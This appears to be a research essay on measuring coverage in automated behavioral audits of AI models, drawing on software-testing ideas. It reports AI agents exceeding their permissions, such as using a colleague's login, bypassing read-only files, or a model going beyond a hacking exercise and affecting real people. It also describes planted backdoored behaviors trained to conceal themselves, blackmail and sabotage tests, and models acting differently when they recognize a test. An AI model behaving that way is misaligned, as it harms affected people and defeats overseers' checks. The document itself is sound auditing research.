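| GPT-2 | 128,000 | 39% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 65,000 | 35% |
| Pythia 70M | 32,000 | 26–36% |

The two rows for GPT-2 describe the same model measured with different SAEs. The larger SAE had about twice as many active features as the smaller one (roughly 50,000 against 23,000), but its coverage was 39%, compared with 72% for the smaller one. An auditor could therefore nearly double coverage by switching to the smaller SAE, without running any new scenarios.

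Some features may never activate on any realistic text. Researchers call these dead features, and like unreachable code, they keep coverage below 100%. A dead feature is hard to distinguish from one that responds only to something rare. This matters to auditors because a feature that responds to a rare kind of misconduct would be among the most valuable to cover.

### Are features reliable coverage units?

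A branch is a useful unit of coverage partly because it is clear what it means for a test to reach it. Researchers guess a feature's meaning from texts that activate it, but the feature can also activate on texts that don't fit the guess, or fail to activate on texts that do.

A feature may respond to unrelated things. Joshi and colleagues mention one in a Gemma model that responds to a legal term, part of a church, Gaelic festivals and spectroscopy. A test about festivals would cover this feature, but the coverage report would not show that the other three subjects were untested.

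A feature may also fail to activate on a text that fits its apparent meaning. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. They collected 15 texts that activated a feature and had a language model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it. Average sensitivity was 92–94% for SAEs with 65,000 features and 85–87% for those with a million.

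These averages are high, but some features failed badly. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to no more than half of the similar texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. People compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it, and judged 79% of them indistinguishable. They judged 83% indistinguishable when the texts did activate the feature, so a poor choice of new texts does not explain the failures.

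Absorption is one reason an SAE feature can fail to activate on its own topic. If an SAE has a feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the mathematics feature may not activate on algebra problems, because training penalizes using two features where one is enough. An audit full of algebra could then appear not to have covered mathematics. Likewise, if a "threat" feature never activated during an audit, the audit might still have contained threats, because a more specific feature for blackmail could have activated instead.

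The averages may also be too favorable for auditors. Tian and colleagues excluded features that had fewer than 15 examples in two million words and word fragments, and those that often stopped responding when the examples were shortened. These two rules removed 51% of the features in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in SAEs with a million. The excluded features include those that respond to rare or long-running situations, which many audits set out to create.

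*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs and describes two further checks. The first is to train a new SAE on the same model and see whether it produces the same features. If it doesn't, two auditors could report different gaps for the same transcripts. Even a feature that keeps reappearing may not mean what its label suggests. The second check is to train SAEs on a model with random weights. In several settings, standard interpretability scores were similar for random and trained models, so a high score doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned.

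Features can still help an auditor find gaps. If no scenario activated a feature for medical advice, the auditor can read the transcripts to check whether the subject is missing, much as a developer would look into an unexecuted line. A percentage calculated from thousands of features is harder to justify, because nobody can check each feature by hand.

### Guiding an audit by predicted success

Activations can guide an audit without measuring coverage. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) uses them to predict which conversations are heading toward bad behavior.

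They treat an audit as a tree of possible conversations. At each step, the auditor can send different messages, and each message leads to a new branch. A judge scores every reply from 0 to 1 for a particular behavior, such as sycophancy. The value of a point in the conversation combines its own score with what can follow:

V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × max V(s′)

Here r(s) is the judge's score at point s, and s′ stands for the points one turn later. Suppose the scores along a branch are 0, 0.1 and 0.8. The last point has a value of 0.8, the one before it 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and the first 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74. The first reply was harmless, but it gets a high value because it led to a harmful one.

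We can't know the rest of a new conversation in advance, so Jao and Lampinen trained a separate probe for each behavior to predict the value from the current turn. Each probe is a weighted sum of the target's activations. A second version, which used the average instead of the maximum in the formula, worked about as well.

The probe guides a beam search that keeps four conversations going at once. Each turn, the auditor proposes two new messages for each conversation. The target answers all eight, and the search continues from the four replies with the highest predicted values. After 12 turns, the target has written 96 replies.

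Jao and Lampinen tested this on three sizes of Gemma 3 with 18 behaviors. They compared it with a standard Petri audit that used as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and with a beam search that chose its four conversations at random. The table shows how much each search raised the highest judge score, averaged over the behaviors:

| Target | Random choice, compared with Petri | Choice by probe, compared with Petri |
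|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.24 | +0.30 to +0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.15 | +0.22 to +0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.15 | +0.22 to +0.24 |

Most of the improvement came from exploring several conversations at once. The probes consistently added another 0.06 to 0.10. The text fuzzer with coverage feedback had no such random comparison, so its gain could also have come mostly from the way it searched rather than from the feedback.

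A probe chose conversations about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which needed 288 extra calls per audit. The probe used far less compute because it only reads activations that the target produces anyway. Probes trained on conversations with the 4B model also worked on the larger models. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, they reached an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. A developer could therefore train probes on an old model before auditing its successor, which may misbehave too rarely to provide training examples.

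A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code, whereas an auditor using a value probe favors conversations that resemble the start of earlier failures. Crashes are too rare to guide a fuzzer, but a judge can give a slightly sycophantic reply an intermediate score, which gives the auditor a more direct signal than novelty.

A probe needs a named behavior and past examples of it, so it can't guide an audit toward misconduct that nobody has thought to score. It may also steer every audit the same way. Jao and Lampinen measured the highest score in each audit. By that measure, ten audits that all provoked the same sycophantic reply would do as well as ten that each found a different problem.

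Their setup could also test novelty as a guide for the search. The same beam search could choose the conversations whose activations are farthest from any seen before, as TensorFuzz does, or combine that distance with predicted value. Counting distinct failures would then show whether searching for novelty finds problems that the probes miss, and comparison with the random version would show how much of the gain comes from the search itself.

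## What auditing tools report, and tests on models with planted behaviors

An auditor could publish any of these measures along with the findings. So far, the developers of the main auditing tools have mostly published how many scenarios they ran and what the scenarios were about.

### Petri's library of seeds

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 seed instructions and used them to test 14 models. The seeds dealt with deception, sycophancy, self-preservation, power-seeking and several other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic acknowledged that 111 scenarios were not enough to explore many possible edge cases.

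Version 2.0 followed in January 2026 with 70 more seeds, for a total of 181. The new subjects included collusion between AI agents and private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. To compare models, Anthropic had two auditors run every seed on each target and three judges score every transcript. This produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. The extra transcripts and scores make a model's average more precise, but they all come from the same 181 seeds.

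Anthropic warns that the frequency of seeds able to provoke a behavior is "largely arbitrary", and this frequency affects a model's average score. Suppose ten of the original 111 seeds can provoke a certain behavior, and a model scores 0.5 on those and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.045. If Anthropic adds 70 seeds on other subjects, the average falls to 0.028, although the model has not changed. Comparing two models on the same seeds largely avoids this problem for a single behavior. On a broad score such as "misaligned behavior", the mix of seeds can still determine which model scores better if one fails mostly on fraud and the other mostly on sabotage.

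A seed can also run to the end without testing what its author intended. For version 2.0, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, partly by moving the opportunity for misconduct later in the conversation and surrounding it with routine material. Some targets then overlooked or ignored the opportunity, but a count of seeds still includes those runs.

Anthropic used Petri to test a scenario in which a model working for a company finds evidence of wrongdoing, changing one detail at a time. How often models tried to report the company depended on how freely they could act, whether the company's leaders were complicit, and how serious the wrongdoing was. Some models tried to report even harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. Details that affect behavior this much are good candidates for the factors in a covering array.

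Later in 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs and announced version 3.0. Users can now adapt the auditor and the target separately, and an add-on tests a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in everyday use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an introduction to the current version, describes more than 170 built-in seeds, which users can select by tag, and 38 qualities for the judge to score. It lists options for settings such as the choice of seeds and the number of turns, but none that calculates coverage. Users could count the seeds under each tag, which would at least reveal neglected topics.

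### Bloom, Gram and the audits of Claude

Petri searches broadly for misconduct, whereas Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025) measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. Bloom takes a description of the behavior, writes many scenarios around it, runs them and scores the results. A diversity setting controls how different the scenarios are. With 50 scenarios and a diversity of 0.2, Bloom writes ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. If the ten were unrelated and the variations were near-copies, the Vendi score of all 50 would be about 10.

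A model also rates the variety of the finished set from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues generated six sets with different diversity settings, and the ratings followed the settings closely, although the rating model had no access to them. The rating therefore detects repetition. The experiment did not test whether more varied sets reveal more misconduct.

Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores were similar across runs for scenarios with a very high or very low average, but varied a lot for those in the middle. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since five scores between 1 and 10 can average 10 only if they are all 10. Still, an auditor can most easily misjudge the scenarios in the middle from a single run.

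Google DeepMind's Gram tests for sabotage by AI agents that write code or do research. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs across 17 scenarios, often because they were overeager. The rate tended to fall close to zero when scenarios were more realistic and didn't nudge the models toward misconduct. An overall rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If every scenario had the same number of runs, the models could have misbehaved occasionally in all 17, or in a third to a half of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 16.

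The audit of Claude Mythos Preview was much larger. In the system card, the document released with a new model, Anthropic reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. One session could contain dozens of separate conversations. Judges scored several dozen qualities, including fraud and warmth.

Two auditors each worked through the whole list. One was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced safeguards, and the other was Mythos Preview itself. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at provoking surprising and concerning behavior, but any coverage measure based on the list would give both auditors the same score. The choice of auditor changed the specific findings but not the overall trends between models.

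Anthropic calls this audit "broad-coverage" but gives no coverage score. It describes one possible gap in a footnote. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early version of Mythos Preview behaved in a concerning way, so a new model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look safer than it was. Anthropic did not think this affected the results much, but was looking for ways to improve coverage without reusing such sessions.

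The table shows what Anthropic's announcements, the Bloom release, Gram's abstract and the system card give:

| Tool or audit | Scenarios | Description of scope | Measure of variety or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, first release | 111 | List of behaviors | None |
| Petri 2.0 | 181 | List of behaviors and situations | None |
| Bloom | 100 per set in the published comparisons | One behavior at a time | Diversity rating from 1 to 10 |
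| Gram | 17 | Sabotage by coding and research agents | None |
| Mythos Preview audit | About 1,150 | List of scored qualities and types of scenario | None |

Anthropic keeps many of its scenarios private, because future models might otherwise see them in training and recognize the tests. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate coverage themselves. But Anthropic could publish a Vendi score, or the share of pairs of factors that the scenarios include, without revealing much about any particular scenario.

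Later system cards kept the audit. In September 2026, Anthropic included a section on the audit's potential blind spots in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The card for Mythos 5.2, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), again includes an automated behavioral audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes that card's finding that awareness of being tested influenced the model's behavior in 43% of audit transcripts. Like Petri's averages, this percentage depends on the mix of scenarios.

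### Planting behaviors in a model

A count of scenarios can't show how many problems an audit missed, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Software researchers address the same difficulty with mutants, which are copies of a program with deliberately introduced faults. Auditors can similarly instruct or train a model to misbehave in a particular way and check whether an audit detects it.

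The quickest way to plant a behavior is to instruct the model to show it. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models standing instructions to show one of ten odd behaviors, and hid the instructions from the auditor and the judge. Bloom clearly distinguished nine of the ten instructed models from the same model without instructions. It did not clearly distinguish the one told to promote itself, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Mutation testers have a similar problem with mutants that behave exactly like the original program. Bloom also had a description of each behavior from the start, so this tested how well it measures known behaviors, not how well it finds unknown ones.

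For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to test auditors. They made four models for each behavior, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it, for 56 models in total.

To plant a behavior, the researchers trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. The models trained on these documents show the behavior when their system prompt identifies them as PRISM-4.

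Many of the models admitted the behavior when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, without further training, models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts and models trained on documents to about 51%. The researchers therefore collected confessions, had another model remove the admissions, and trained the targets on the edited versions. For half of the targets, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to do, which reduced the confession rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

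Some of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others depend on the situation. One model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues checked each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior, and all 56 models showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama did.

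### Which tools helped the auditor

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in every setup, and in 12 of the 13 setups it also had an additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten behaviors that the target might have, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each setup 16 times on every model, for 11,648 audits in total. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the success rate does not reflect false alarms.

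Three of the tools change how the auditor gets text from the target. Text completion gives the target ordinary text to continue, without the chat format. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling fixes the first words of the target's reply. Each tool also has a batch version, in which another model writes varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results to the auditor.

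| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, batch version | 58.0% |
| User sampling, batch version | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, batch version | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tools, plain version | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The batch tools supplied many more prompts as well as more varied ones, so their success does not show that variety itself helps auditors find misconduct. Auditors with plain text completion never used it in two thirds of the runs. Tool output also did not count toward the limit of 25,000 tokens, so the batch versions could produce far more replies from the target. Comparing a batch of varied prompts with an equally large batch of prompts that resemble one another would separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

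User sampling, in which the target writes the user's messages, was particularly good at revealing a hidden trigger. With ordinary chat, the auditor rarely discovered that one model favors Anthropic's researchers, because it seldom posed as one. With user sampling, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on the clue. AFL++ similarly copies the answer to a password check instead of guessing it. With the batch version of user sampling, the auditor identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

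SAEs helped little across all the models, but their features provided clues in some cases. One model opposes AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On one version of it, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could see which features were active, because some of them concerned AI governance. The auditor used these features as hints about what to ask and did not try to cover a list of them. Batch prefilling and batch text completion, which don't examine a model's internals, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

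The Petri result shows how a narrow set of scenarios can limit an audit, though other factors contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 seeds from the first version of Petri on each target and gave the auditor the 50 transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behavior. With these transcripts, the auditor identified the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited usefulness to its default seeds, which largely concerned opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Auditors that read Petri's summaries also questioned the target only about a third as often, so they had less chance of noticing anything the seeds had missed.

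Sometimes auditors had the evidence but misinterpreted it. One planted behavior was to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditors took it for sycophancy. A coverage measure would count this behavior as exercised, even though the auditors failed to recognize it.

### How closely planted behaviors resemble natural ones

Planted behaviors are good evidence only to the extent that they resemble real ones, just as mutants must resemble real bugs. In AuditBench, the results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged over the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker method of hiding the behavior, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger method. On the latter models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than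 2.1 percentage points.

Batch text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. Those documents described the models' behavior, so asking the models to continue a text may have recovered some of that material. A flaw that develops by accident in normal training may not be described in the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. They do not know which of their four types of model best represents how hard future systems will be to audit.

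In an earlier experiment, Anthropic checked whether a planted behavior was more than a set of memorized habits. It taught a model about 52 errors made by reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then tested the model on the other five to see whether it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. A planted behavior that extends to cases outside its training is probably a better stand-in for a natural one, though it can still be easier to detect.

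Researchers could measure the resemblance more directly, as Just and colleagues did when they checked whether tests that expose real faults also kill mutants. They would need known cases of natural misconduct. In the Petri 2.0 comparison, for example, Anthropic found that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them. A researcher could plant similar behavior in another model and check whether the same scenarios expose it in both.

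### An experiment to validate a coverage measure

Sheshadri and colleagues used AuditBench to compare tools and did not grade each audit by its coverage. But they have released their models, which would suit an experiment on whether audits with higher coverage find more:

1. Write 1,000 scenarios without consulting the list of planted behaviors.
2. Have one auditor model run every scenario on each of the 56 models and on the original Llama.
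3. Have a judge mark the transcripts in which the target shows its planted behavior.
4. Put together many sets of 50 scenarios that cost about the same to run, from very repetitive to very varied.
5. Calculate each proposed coverage measure for every set.
6. Rank the sets by coverage and by the number of planted behaviors they expose, and calculate the agreement.

This would take 57,000 conversations, about three times as many as Gupta and colleagues ran for Bloom's published comparisons. A researcher could then assemble thousands of sets from the same transcripts with little extra work, much as Inozemtseva and Holmes drew thousands of test suites from each program's existing tests. The researcher could also include measures based on activations, because the models' weights are public and an SAE for Llama 3.3 exists.

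The people who write the scenarios should not know the planted behaviors, or they might write a scenario for each one and make any grid look better than it is. The sets need to take the same amount of auditing, because a longer audit tends to have higher coverage and also to find more. Auditing the original Llama shows how often the judge reports a behavior that nobody planted. Elicited coverage would be a poor measure to test in this experiment, because exposing a planted behavior could itself raise the coverage.

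The auditor model also has to stay the same for scores to be comparable. Gupta and colleagues had several models run the same Bloom scenarios on an ordinary model and on one instructed to show growing enthusiasm. Most auditors clearly brought out the behavior, and the instructed model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the difference was only one point.

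Agreement between coverage and findings would probably look strong across all the sets, because 50 versions of one scenario will have low coverage and find little. Ranking only the varied sets is a harder test of coverage, just as code coverage had more trouble ranking well-tested projects.

To calculate split-half reliability, a researcher would divide the behaviors into two halves and keep all four models with the same behavior together. Fourteen behaviors are probably too few. If r₁ is the reliability with one behavior in each half, the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool for exams, predicts the reliability with n in each half:

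rₙ = n r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) r₁)

The formula fits the FuzzBench results. Madadi and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.07 for bug rankings with one program in each half. From that, the formula predicts 0.38 for eight programs in each half, and they measured 0.37. If planted behaviors were about as informative as those programs, seven in each half would give a reliability of 0.35, and reaching 0.8 would take about 53 in each half, or 106 in total. Adding behaviors that every set exposes, as might happen with flattery, or that no set exposes would not raise the reliability.

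Standing instructions are an easy way to create that many behaviors, but they may also be the least natural. The experiment should therefore include some older models with known misconduct that arose naturally, to check that the ranking of the sets stays similar. It should also include harmless models to count false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones, although the three had not been trained to conceal the sabotage.

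A fixed pool of transcripts can test coverage only as a score. Testing it as feedback would require new audits in which the auditor writes each scenario after seeing earlier results. The auditor would build on scenarios that reached new coverage in one group of audits, and on the same number of randomly chosen earlier scenarios in another. If both groups had the same budget, the difference in the number of planted behaviors found would measure how much the feedback contributes.

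## Which objections to code coverage apply to behavioral audits

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the case for measuring coverage in audits rests mostly on its record with software, where testers have raised many objections to it. The table lists the main ones, plus one that rarely applies to ordinary programs.

| Objection | In a behavioral audit |
|---|---|
| A test can reach a fault without revealing it | Applies, though a judge can notice more kinds of failure than a crash detector |
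| Larger sets of tests have higher coverage, whatever their quality | Applies |
| A score that becomes a target stops measuring quality | Applies, and developers can also train the model on similar tests |
| The choice of coverage units is arbitrary | Much worse |
| Tests that cover the same unit can have different results | Worse |
| The same test can have different results from run to run | Minor for most programs, serious here |
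| The target may behave differently because it recognizes the test | New |

### Reaching a situation without seeing the misconduct

Tests can execute the code behind Heartbleed any number of times without exposing the fault, and audits can likewise run a scenario without exposing the behavior they are looking for. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) studied whether coding agents go beyond what users ask of them. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to submit some code. The server rejects the agent's own login, but a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. Depending on the model, the agent used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 audits. An auditor who ran this scenario once would probably find nothing and still mark "access to someone else's login" as covered.

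The four steps from the theory of testing apply to audits with small changes. First, the auditor has to create the situation, which is the only step that coverage measures. The target then has to misbehave in it, the misbehavior has to show in the transcript, and the judge has to recognize it.

The last step, detecting a failure, is in one respect easier in audits than in fuzzing, because a judge can flag any behavior on its list, not only crashes. But judges are less reliable than crash detectors.

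The best reply to this objection is that code coverage also measures only the first step, and knowing when that step is missing is still useful. An auditor can avoid overstating the result by publishing how many runs created each situation and how many of those runs ended in misconduct. The Magma benchmark reports a similar pair of numbers for fuzzers.

### Bigger audits cover more

Adding scenarios can raise an audit's coverage but never lower it, so a large, careless audit will often outscore a small, careful one. Researchers still disagree about whether studies of code coverage should hold the number of tests constant. An auditor comparing two methods of writing scenarios should at least give both the same budget.

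It also matters whether that budget is counted in scenarios or turns. With 1,000 turns of conversation, an auditor can run 1,000 scenarios of one turn or 50 scenarios of 20 turns. The short scenarios will probably cover more topics, but they can't expose a model that gives in only after the user's tenth plea. Including the number of turns as a factor in the grid would at least show that long conversations are missing.

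Groce and colleagues compared test suites with equal budgets. They generated 192 suites for each of two versions of SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine, and gave every suite 30 minutes of random testing. Branch coverage correlated modestly with the number of faults detected, at 0.31 for one version and 0.36 for the other.

Half of these suites came from a standard random tester and half from a modified one that changes the odds of different inputs from test to test, which typically improves both coverage and fault detection. When Groce and colleagues looked at each half separately, the correlation practically disappeared in three of the four groups and remained at 0.29 in the fourth, the standard suites on the newer version.

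So coverage helped distinguish the better tester from the worse one, but was mostly useless for ranking suites from the same tester. Groce and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because suites from the same random tester differ only by chance. If audits work the same way, coverage could help a developer choose between two methods of writing scenarios, but not between two batches written by the same method.

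### Scores that become targets

Groce and colleagues warn against "testing to the test", which means writing a suite to reach a required coverage percentage and expecting it to find faults. They advise testers to write good suites that also meet the requirement. An auditor could make the same mistake by putting one weak scenario in every empty cell of a grid.

With audits, the developer can also train the target on scenarios like the ones in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured what happens then. They used three tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data:

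| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better responses that often discuss ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

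On these tests, the last two models look equally good. Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits that were not used in training. In those audits, training on similar scenarios did not reduce misalignment, and the model trained to give advice did best. Its training data looked quite different from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it.

Kutasov and colleagues call training on such close matches risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

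A coverage score would not reflect this. The blackmail scenarios would count as covered both before and after the training, but a clean result on them would no longer be much evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

The remedy is to keep some tests out of training, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their separate audits. Holding back whole categories is safer than holding back individual scenarios, because in this experiment, training on newly written scenarios that only resembled the tests was enough to lower the score to 1%.

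Raising a public score is also becoming easier. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude, working on its own, raised other models' scores on public benchmarks for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on, without reducing the models' capabilities. The improvements may well extend beyond the benchmarks, but only tests outside the training process can establish that.

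### A list that the auditor writes

For code, the choice of coverage unit often makes little difference to how test suites rank. In an audit, the choice of scenarios can determine which model looks worst, as it did in Lim and Neo's three scenarios:

| Scenario | Model that misbehaved most often |
|---|---|
| A colleague's login is in a nearby file | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The agent has to edit a file that is read-only | GPT-5.6 Terra |
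| The user asks questions but requests no changes | Kimi K3 |

An auditor who used only one of these scenarios would reach a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. The three models had similar average scores for overeagerness, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model's average differed by 0.47 to 0.67 points between its best and worst scenarios, while the models' averages within any one scenario differed by at most 0.43. Petri's averages depend on the mix of seeds for the same reason.

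The list is also easy to manipulate. An auditor can raise the coverage percentage by deleting a difficult category from the list, even though the model can still misbehave in that category. A programmer can also raise code coverage by deleting obsolete code, but the deleted code can no longer fail.

Using records of real conversations reduces the auditor's freedom but doesn't eliminate it. Lim and Neo built their audits on 100 recorded coding sessions from a pool of 716. A random draw would have taken about 30 of the 100 from a single codebase, so they spread the selection across projects. The sample covered more varied situations, but it no longer reflected how often each kind of work occurred in the pool.

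An arbitrary list can still support a fair comparison if every auditor uses the same one. Someone other than the auditor should write it before the audit begins. The auditor can also calculate coverage with several reasonable lists. If one audit covers more than another on all of them, the choice of list hardly matters. It is more important to tell readers when the ranking changes with the list than to give them any single percentage.

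### Categories that hide differences

A category is a useful unit only if its scenarios tend to fail together, and training may weaken that tendency. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If training fixes half the scenarios in a category, an auditor who tests only one of the fixed scenarios could wrongly conclude that the whole category is fixed.

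Small details of a scenario can affect a model's behavior. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Few auditors would think to include the assistant's name as a factor in a grid.

The best way to divide scenarios can also depend on the target model. Lim and Neo repeated the read-only file scenario with an explicit rule against bypassing file protections. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. For the first two models, it makes sense to treat scenarios with and without the rule as separate units. For Kimi K3, this division separates good behavior from bad much less cleanly.

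Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a related problem among its limitations. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

An auditor can check for this problem by running several scenarios from the same category. If the results vary widely, the category needs more scenarios or should be split into narrower categories.

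### One run shows little

The receipt function gives the same price every time it gets the same order. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same scenario can end well once and badly the next time. If a behavior appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, then:

P(it appears at least once in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior appears in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in two runs is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 59 runs.

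| Share of runs with the behavior | Chance that two runs show it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 5 |
| 21% | 37% | 13 |
| 5% | 9.75% | 59 |
| 1% | 2% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2,995 |

The 21% comes from an incident in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network while leaving its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. If AISI had run the exercise only once, it would probably have seen nothing wrong.

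Running all 181 of Petri 2.0's seeds 59 times would take 10,679 conversations per target, instead of the 362 in Anthropic's comparison of models.

Auditors don't always need that many, because they can look for the same behavior in many scenarios. Suppose one in ten scenarios in a large category provokes misconduct in half of its runs, and the other nine never do, so the average rate is 5%. Running one randomly chosen scenario 20 times has about a 10% chance of revealing the misconduct, because that scenario probably never provokes it. Running 20 randomly chosen scenarios once each has a 64% chance.

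When auditors don't know which scenarios are dangerous, spreading a fixed number of runs over randomly chosen scenarios is, on average, at least as good a way to find misconduct as repeating one of them. It is better unless all the scenarios have the same rate of misconduct. So although the randomness of a model's behavior makes a coverage score less informative, it also gives auditors a good reason to vary their scenarios. They still need repeated runs to estimate how often a model misbehaves in one situation, such as when it has access to a company's payments.

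### Targets that recognize the test

A program under test can differ from the version that people use. Developers sometimes remove checksum checks before fuzzing, but they know what they have changed. A language model may behave differently when its input shows signs of a test, without the auditor knowing.

Recent models often think about this possibility. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. Considering the question doesn't necessarily affect what the model does. The figure of 43% for the same model's audit transcripts counts only cases where a judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice. cheema gives corresponding figures of 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models, and objects that Anthropic doesn't report how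 much the awareness changed behavior or in which direction.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what this means for testing in general. One model might never deceive anyone, while another deceives users only when it sees no sign of a test. If every scenario in an audit contains such a sign, the two models will produce the same kinds of transcripts. Adding more scenarios won't help unless some of them lack the sign.

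Santos-Grueiro proves more generally that if a model can respond to signs of testing, no finite set of behavioral tests can single out its underlying alignment. The tests can only narrow it down to possibilities that all look the same under the tested conditions. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply perfectly when a prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation, and it behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how often it does so by accident. Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests can still find concrete failures and put an upper bound on how badly a model behaves under the tested conditions.

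One way to remove the signs is to start from real conversations. Lim and Neo's continuation audits work as follows:

1. Take a recorded session between a person and a coding agent.
2. Have a language model choose a point where the planned scenario would fit naturally, and cut the session there.
3. Give the auditor the session up to the cut. It continues the conversation for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the tool results.
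4. Have a judge read the whole transcript but score only what the target does after the cut.

To measure realism, a judge compared each transcript with one from a separate set of real sessions and chose the more realistic of the two. It chose the original sessions in 43% of comparisons, the continuation audits in 42%, and audits that Petri built from scratch for the same scenarios in 29%. In all 900 continuation audits, no target said it was in a test, and five seemed unsure. One of 100 untouched real sessions was also flagged in this way.

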